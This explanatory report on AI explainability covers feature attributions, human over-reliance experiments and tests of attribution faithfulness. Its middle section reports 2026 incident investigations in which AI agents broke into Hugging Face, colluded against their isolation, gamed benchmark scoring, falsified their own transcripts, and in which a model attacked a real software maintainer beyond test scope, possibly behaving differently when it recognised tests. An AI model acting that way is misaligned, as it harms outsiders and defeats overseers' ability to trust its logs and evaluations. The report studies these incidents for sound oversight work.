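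The comparison with aviation has two weak points. Engineers know what altitude and engine temperature mean, whereas a recording of a thousand neurons may be no easier to understand than the model itself. Also, people notice a plane crash, but they may never notice a wrong label, or may notice it only after the temporary store has overwritten the picture. The random sample therefore matters, because it is the only part of the record that is kept whether or not the model or the crew flags a possible error.

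### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

The technicians in the example had an advantage because the unit had told them which photographs were wrong. A fault is harder to find in a model that appears to be working. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example of explanations revealing such a fault. The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language. He was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

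Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type based on Fisher vectors, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses with excellent accuracy. The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that works backwards through a model and divides its output score among the pixels. The neural network's score came mainly from the horse and rider. For the older classifier, the most important area in some pictures was the lower left corner, which contained a small text tag naming the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. People had used the collection for years without noticing the tags, because they did not look through the photographs one by one.

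The researchers confirmed the fault by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, but the neural network's score hardly changed. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also had a fault. It accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of other pictures, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the plain blue filling around pictures of the sky. The researchers had inspected attribution maps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this. They found it with a program that groups a category's maps by similar patterns, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For horses, the program found four groups: a horse with its rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag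 in wide pictures, and the hurdles and other surroundings of riding. A person still had to judge that the tags were a bad reason to label a picture as a horse, and worse than the rider.

This is good evidence that attributions can expose a fault that accuracy tests miss. It doesn't show how often they do, because the researchers chose the examples to demonstrate the method. Measuring how often requires planting known faults and counting how many an explanation reveals.

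In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs. In one version of the training data, they placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. When they tested the resulting model on pictures of only sky or bamboo, it labelled 97 per cent of them with the animal that had appeared against that background in training, so it had learned the backgrounds.

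They then tried 15 attribution methods on 190 pictures. For each picture, they compared the map with one for the same background without the animal. Identical maps would score 1, and random noise scored almost 0. The methods averaged between 0.78 and 0.98, so the maps reflected the background. They also compared the maps with a mask that gave all the importance to the background. On this comparison, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two below 0.1. A technician who picked one of those two might have got a less helpful map.

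Wrong labels in the training data were much harder to detect. The researchers swapped the labels of 10 per cent of the training pictures and compared the maps for these pictures with maps from a model trained on the right labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would have given a technician little reason to suspect the labels. They also found that maps for pictures unlike the training data can look much like maps from a model trained on such pictures, so a map of the harvester might look normal.

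Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures of four breeds at a time, with the model's answers and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. Some saw saliency maps, some saw SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over slightly altered copies of the picture, and some saw integrated gradients. These were the median ratings:

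| Model | Saliency map | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants rejected the model with wrong labels most firmly, mainly because its answers were visibly wrong. With the background fault, most of them noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some still recommended the model. With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same as for the sound model.

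Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using attributions. The ratings are a little more encouraging, since they fell from 4 to 2 for the background fault with two of the three kinds of map. The participants also had a harder job than a technician, because they had only the maps and the answers. They couldn't change a background and run the model again, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed a suspicion.

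In the 2020 experiments, the researchers knew which fault they had planted and could check the maps for it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up study, argues that identifying the misleading signal is the harder task. Explanations have often worked when people already suspected a signal, but seem to work less well for unexpected ones. The blue borders fit this pattern, because experts looked at the maps and still missed them. The tag is a counterexample, though an easy one, since a bright patch in the corner of a horse picture is obviously odd.

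This is more encouraging for maintenance than for acceptance testing, because a field report gives maintainers a specific fault to suspect, which acceptance testers lack. The technicians knew which lorries the system had got wrong and could compare them with ones it had got right, and the difference suggested that the ground was the cause. Testers who want to find such a fault before the system enters service should expect less from the maps and put more effort into grouping them, editing images and trying new conditions.

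### Reconstructing what agents did

A classifier's log can be short because each decision has one input and one output. AI agents, which use language models to carry out long tasks by running commands, leave a transcript of their written reasoning, their actions and the results. Two investigations in 2026 show how much investigators can learn from these transcripts.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Their main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left on a message board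 they were not supposed to have.

The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The transcripts also suggested that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scoring worked. The benchmark's creators had unintentionally included many tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and agents with such tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring. Investigators could have detected the attack from a log of network traffic, but the log would not have led them to the faulty tasks.

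The investigators also measured how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, but that gaps in the transcripts reduced the share they could read to a little over 90 per cent. The check was worthwhile because they had begun with only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, and the larger collection led them to expand and revise their account significantly.

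The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate when each action took place and check their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. Those the investigators found were all small, obvious experiments, but more skilful falsifications would have been harder to detect. The investigators also couldn't replay the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

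The three investigators also had far too much to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to other AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

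The falsified entries are the biggest difference from the lorry case. A classifier can't alter its own log because it can only produce labels, but an agent that can run commands may be able to. These agents tried because they believed the automatic scorer would read their transcripts. Designers should therefore keep an agent's log on a separate system that the agent can't reach, and compare it with other evidence, such as network records.

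Investigators also need to know which records to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It missed a fourth because Anthropic was wrong about which tests had internet access and left out the existing transcripts that contained it. Anthropic found this case in August while collecting transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no further cases as serious.

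The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. A single report of a lorry on a farm track is only an anomaly to a technician, but 20 such reports give a good idea of where to look, and repeated reports should help in the same way with agents.

### Replaying an incident with one thing changed

The second investigation could do what METR's could not, because the model was still available. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) states that on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of AI models' hacking skills, so ordinary network monitoring raised the alarm, rather than a reading of the models' reasoning. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of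 43 runs, its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The model had described its target as simulated in the transcript, which appeared to explain the attack. If it had really mistaken the maintainer for a simulation, clearer information about the maintainer should have prevented the attack.

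Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI. They summarised the transcript up to just before the attack, using the same process that had managed the model's memory during the original test. They then added facts to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the results of the model's commands, so the model could not harm anyone.

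After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. A lack of information therefore can't explain the attack, although that was a natural conclusion from the transcript alone. As with putting tarmac under the lorries, the method is to change one thing, run the case again, and see whether the output changes. Agents need many more runs because the same starting point can lead to different actions each time.

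Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the behaviour arose because training rewarded finishing tasks in a way that biased the model's reasoning towards whatever let it continue, but they lacked the information about training to confirm this. In the terms of the lorry case, they had the log and the model but no data card. Much of their evidence consists of the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not be faithful, and the model may have behaved differently because its surroundings were simulated.

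Järviniemi and colleagues also found it hard to judge whether later versions were any better, a difficulty that classifiers don't present. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the full attack on an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. For a classifier, such a drop on varied new cases would be strong evidence of a repair. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's later models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Maintainers who retest a repaired agent need scenarios that it can't easily distinguish from real work, and records from actual use to compare with the results.

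## Do explanations help users rely on a system only when it is right?

A technician can replace the mud in a stored photograph and run the classifier again, but an operator usually has no time for that and must accept or reject the label without knowing whether it is right. Designers display explanations in the hope that operators will notice a wrong label when the reason given for it is bad. In most experiments this has not worked well. Explanations have often led people to accept more of a system's outputs, including the wrong ones. They have sometimes helped, mostly when they gave people a quick way to check the answer.

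### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is the share of a system's wrong outputs that users accept, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that they reject. Appropriate reliance means keeping both low. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that requires people both to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

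Suppose the vehicle classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 80 right. An operator accepts or changes each label and, after rejecting a wrong one, always supplies the right one. Adding explanations might have this effect:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
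| Over-reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Correct final labels | 80 | 80 |

With the explanations, the operator would let through four more of the classifier's mistakes and wrongly override four fewer of its correct labels. Final accuracy would stay the same, so a tester who measured only that would conclude that the explanations made no difference. A tester who measured only how often the operator agreed with the classifier would see a rise from 84 to 92 and might take it for an improvement. The change would be harmful if the classifier's mistakes were more dangerous than the operator's, for example if the classifier labelled a harvester as an armoured carrier.

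Measuring over-reliance also requires a baseline, because people can agree with a system's wrong answer without relying on it. Someone who guesses between two answers will pick the wrong one half the time, and some people would have made the system's mistake on their own. Researchers therefore often include a group that works without the system.

Some studies can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct, so any increase in agreement counted as an improvement.

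A similar problem arises when the AI is much more accurate than the people it advises. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had raised people's accuracy. In one, people working alone identified fake reviews 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. When the gap is that large, people do better by agreeing with the AI more often, whether or not they understand the explanation.

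### Why higher trust ratings are poor evidence

Many studies measure users' trust in a system with a questionnaire because that is easier than testing their decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The correlation could mean that explanations help people recognise good systems, or that they make all systems more convincing.

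Studies that measured both people's trust and their decisions give some support to the second interpretation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked people to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI. Those who rated the AI as more trustworthy accepted more of its wrong suggestions about which ingredient to remove, but not significantly more of its right ones. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tested an assistant that explains a model through conversation, higher trust was associated with less under-reliance but more over-reliance. The two effects offset each other, and the more trusting participants did not perform significantly better.

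Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
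|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate without making them more confident, and the explanation did the opposite.

### Early experiments with classifiers and simple models

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, to test whether explanations do more than encourage agreement. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the classifier. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument written by an expert.

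On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 per cent of the time, more than either alone. Accuracy was 88 per cent when highlights for the predicted answer were added. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks compared with showing only the answer and confidence.

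The averages hid opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the LSAT, but more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped there because most people could already see the AI's mistakes and learned to be wary.

Another display gave reasons for the AI's second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. One possible reason is that people who doubt a wrong answer still have to find the right one.

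*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are better at judging when to rely on a model if they can see its actual rule. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple additive model. In the first experiment, the model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either the amount it added for each feature or only its prediction. The predictions were the same across these conditions for nearly every apartment.

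People who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed those. On ordinary apartments, all of them would have done better by following their model exactly.

Seeing the model's workings was a disadvantage when the model made a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the strange layout. In the fourth experiment they added a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. It was also absent in the third experiment, in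 which people wrote down their own estimates before they knew about the model.

The Pentagon's manual includes an item on whether users can predict a system's actions. The people who saw the two-feature model would have scored well on it, but they were worse at correcting a serious error. Testers therefore need to measure both how well users predict a system's actions and how well they correct its errors.

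### Clinicians and biased models

Most of these participants were online volunteers with no special knowledge. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

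The researchers tested a standard model and models they had deliberately biased. One of the biased models, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray behind the model's output. Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. With AI, their accuracy changed as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
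|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the models were biased, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the percentage points of accuracy that clinicians had lost. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have done nothing, or may have prevented more than half the harm. Even at the top of that range, the clinicians would have been less accurate than they were without AI.

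This result is discouraging because the heat maps did contain a warning. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' university, that the maps highlighted irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand what the heat map means. An expert on lungs may never have learned what it means when a pneumonia model responds to bone.

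The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a smaller study of specialists with similar results. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map. The second increase was not statistically significant.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference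 to either comparison. Much of the research since 2020 had concentrated on these two features, and Vaccaro and colleagues recommended that researchers shift their attention elsewhere.

### Making people think first, or making answers easy to check

Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people consider a problem before they accepted the AI's answer. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement that tasted similar. The AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The ordinary displays showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the others, to see them, people had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The researchers analysed 199 people's answers.

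When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people followed it 64 per cent of the time with the ordinary displays and 48 per cent of the time with the displays designed to make them think. The share of correct answers on these questions rose from 8 to 27 per cent, still far below the 49 per cent that people with no AI got right.

Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with the two types of display, at 56 and 57 per cent, compared with 42 per cent without AI. Making people think therefore reduced over-reliance without improving overall accuracy. This could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

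Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people over-rely on AI when checking its answers takes too much effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, a sensible person may skip it. They tested this by asking 731 people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

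In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In 50 by 50 mazes, which are hard to solve by eye, it reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When the researchers replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right"), over-reliance was about as high as with no explanation, because following the directions took so much work.

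Two further results fit the same account. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, although the group is too small to show that nobody ever would. People also over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, so they were able to check more carefully and did so when the pay was higher.

A maze is an especially favourable case for explanation because any route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is correct, however the AI found it. A heat map over a vehicle does not show whether the vehicle is a tank.

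### Recent trials with language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied how such explanations affected 308 people who answered difficult questions with objectively right answers, with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's responses in advance and varied whether each was right, whether it gave supporting details, and whether it linked to sources. They call the supporting details explanations, but do not assume that these describe how the model reached its answer.

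Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources increased acceptance of right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced acceptance of wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, though the evidence for this is limited because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

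*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), a US Army Research Laboratory study, tested whether more persuasive explanations have a stronger effect. The 320 participants, recruited online, judged whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a pupil would pass a class. All of them saw predictions from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and some also saw its explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

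Neither changing the style of explanation nor leaving it out made a significant difference to accuracy. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. Much of the increase seems to have come from cases in which GPT-4o was wrong, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down, and the full delay was longer than recorded because the timer started only after the whole explanation had appeared on the screen.

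Arguments on both sides may work better than an argument for one. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants saw a language model's guess with its arguments for each of two possible answers, while others saw only the guess. Those who saw the arguments moved less towards the model's guess. Based on the average shifts, someone who began 50 per cent confident in the guess would end at about 74 per cent with the arguments and 83 per cent without them. Participants who saw the arguments were also more accurate when the guess was wrong. There was no evidence that people using the model were more accurate than the model alone.

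Cohen and colleagues found the largest benefit, on LSAT questions. They chose questions so that ChatGPT-5's answers were right 60 per cent of the time, and gave four groups of 20 people different kinds of support:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
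| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance, and only the people who saw them did better than the AI alone. These people scored 24 points higher than the group with no explanation. About 16 of those points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, and the other eight from correcting more of its wrong ones. Under-reliance was therefore the main problem in this experiment, and explanations that simply encouraged agreement would also have reduced it. The improvement in correcting wrong answers is better evidence that people used what the explanations contained.

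The groups in this research were small, however, and people who saw the model's explanations still failed to correct more than half of its wrong answers. In a separate experiment with visual puzzles, language-model explanations did not improve accuracy over the AI's answer alone. People who saw them corrected only 16 per cent of wrong answers, the lowest figure of the four displays, though the differences could have been due to chance.

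The newest meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations than the one from 2024. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for experiments involving generative AI and extracted results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

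That does not establish that explanations help people reject errors. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. They report the benefit only against people working alone, so explanations could produce it just by making people agree more often with a system that outperforms them.

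Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. This resembles the terrain example, where the unit did best by sending the forest photographs to analysts and the rest to the classifier.

### Why the results differ

One account is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. They see that it is fluent and detailed, and accept the answer without examining the reasons. This would explain why Kim and colleagues found that people accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when given explanations. It fits the maze results less well, because written directions that few people would bother to follow did not increase over-reliance. Marusich and colleagues also found that acceptance tapered off with the most persuasive explanations, perhaps because the exaggerated language made people suspicious.

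The effort of checking better explains the maze results and the effect of payment. It can also account for some of the failures, since reading an argument about an LSAT question takes roughly as much effort as answering it. That makes the benefit Cohen and colleagues found on the LSAT surprising. The expert explanations in their study came from Bansal and colleagues, who had limited each to two sentences, which may have left readers little to check. Nobody has yet shown which feature of the language model's explanations produced the benefit.

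Expertise also matters, because people who are good at a task are often better at judging when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. The participants apparently knew enough about birds to tell which of the AI's answers to reject. The clinicians' results suggest that such expertise isn't enough if people can't interpret the explanation.

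Users' limited attention and time also restrict how much explanations can help. An explanation competes with the case itself for the user's attention, as seems to have happened with the three-bathroom apartment. Time pressure should make this worse because it makes every check harder to fit in. A user with two seconds might still spot an error when a route turns blue at a wall, but would not spot one in a paragraph of reasoning. This is a prediction based on the idea that users check less when checking takes more effort. None of these experiments compared explanations with and without time pressure.

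An explanation may fail for several of these reasons at once. The explanations that helped people reject wrong answers often exposed a conflict people could see for themselves, such as a route that crossed a wall or two statements that could not both be true. Sources probably work in the same way, because a reader can check the cited page and find that it does not support the answer. The warning about unusual apartments and the arguments for both sides worked a little differently. They drew attention to the case or to the alternative answer instead of justifying the prediction.

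By this standard, a coloured patch over the harvester would probably do little for the drone operator. The patch would lie on the machine, as expected, and give the operator no reason to doubt the label "armoured carrier". A warning that the photograph was unlike the training data would be more promising, since it resembles the message about unusual apartments. Showing the closest training images would also be more promising than the patch.

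An explanation can help in this way without being faithful. If a language model gives a sound argument for its answer, the reader can check the argument even if the model reached the answer by some other route. Conversely, the heat maps in the clinicians' trial indicated what the biased models were using but didn't restore the accuracy of the diagnoses. An assessor who wants to know whether explanations improve users' decisions therefore has to test that separately from whether the explanations are faithful.

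### From online volunteers to crews

None of these trials tested pilots, air traffic controllers or weapons crews. Even the Army laboratory recruited its participants from a public website. The clinicians are the closest comparison, but they read cases in a survey, without the interruptions of a hospital ward.

Some differences should make crews more careful than volunteers. Crews have far more at stake than a 50-cent bonus, know their task, and can train with a system for weeks, while most of the online sessions lasted less than half an hour. In the 2026 meta-analysis, paid online workers benefited less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much trained people gain from AI.

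Other differences put crews at a disadvantage. A crew member may be watching a radio, a map and a second screen while the classifier is running, which makes its output harder to check. Volunteers often learned whether each decision was right immediately after making it, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues. A crew may not find out for days, if at all.

Errors were also unusually common in the experiments. The AI was wrong on 16 per cent of the reviews that Bansal and colleagues used and 40 per cent of the LSAT questions that Cohen and colleagues chose, partly because researchers need enough errors to measure over-reliance. A classifier with 95 per cent accuracy is wrong 5 per cent of the time. A crew that has just seen 50 correct labels may check the next one less carefully than a volunteer who has just seen an error.

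The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to carry over. The warning against assuming that an explanation will expose errors is more robust, because it held for clinicians as well as volunteers. In the clinicians' trial, expertise and a truthful hint on the screen were not enough to prevent a large loss of accuracy. The trial does not show that explanations increase over-reliance among trained staff, since the estimated effect was slightly in the other direction. To learn how a particular crew will behave, testers have to include wrong outputs in a realistic exercise, at the crew's normal workload, and count how many the crew accepts with and without the explanation.

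## How far do feature attributions show what a model is doing?

The heat maps in the clinicians' trial highlighted the signs that the biased models relied on, and the researchers could check this because they had built in the biases. An assessor who receives a finished classifier has no known bias to compare with the map, so if the map for a "tank" highlights the ground, the assessor can't confirm in this way that the ground produced the label.

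A correct attribution highlights whatever influences the model, even if the model is relying on something it shouldn't. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates this from whether the model has learned the right relationships. If a classifier recognises tanks by the mud, a map that highlights the turret is wrong, even though an operator would find it more convincing than one that highlights the mud. An expert's approval is therefore poor evidence that a map is faithful. Researchers instead test faithfulness by deleting features, scrambling the model or planting a known cause. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, measures of faithfulness are not equivalent, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

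### Deleting the features that score highest

If an attribution is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output most. To check this on a photograph, the tester replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a neutral colour, a few at a time, and records how fast the model's score falls. The tester then does the same with pixels in random order and compares the results. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first.

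Attributions can pass these tests. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), hiding parts of the input in order of their SHAP scores worsened the forecasts much faster than hiding them at random, in all five repetitions.

But the result of a deletion test can depend on what the tester puts in place of the deleted pixels. Suppose a model's score is twice the brightness of pixel A plus the brightness of pixel B, and that A is at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Turning A black lowers the score by 0.2 and turning B black lowers it by 0.9, so a good attribution should rank B first. If the tester instead darkens each pixel by the same small amount, A has twice the effect of B and should rank first. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for linear models. When they compared more than 15 attribution methods on an image network, the ranking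 of the methods changed with the replacement. A vendor could therefore pick a replacement that favours its own tool.

Deleting pixels also produces images unlike those a network was trained on, and the network may fail for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A network trained from scratch on the damaged photographs reached 63.5 per cent, so lost information accounted for only about 13 points of the 76-point drop.

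Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain the network after each deletion. In this test, three basic methods (saliency maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) identified the informative pixels no better than random choice. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did far better. But retraining means that the tester is examining a different model. As in the example of the wheels and the windscreen, a retrained network may do just as well with another feature, and an attribution that had correctly picked the wheels would then score badly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that this kind of test persistently favours blurry maps.

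### Scrambling the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested a less demanding requirement, that a map explaining what a network has learned should change if that learning is erased. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the map for the same picture after each step.

When the network's weights were randomized, saliency maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which resembles a saliency map but discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave the same map even when every weight was random. So did a version of Grad-CAM that incorporates it. With integrated gradients, the scores changed, and the pattern of positive and negative scores soon bore no relation to the original. But the outline of the bird in the picture was still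 visible, so a person looking at the map could easily have missed the difference.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, but the guided backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

These maps looked convincing because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using any model.

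*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. Failing the test on one task is therefore a reason to doubt the method on that task, but not on every task. Passing the test shows even less, since a program that turned the weights into meaningless patterns would also pass.

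### Planting a known cause

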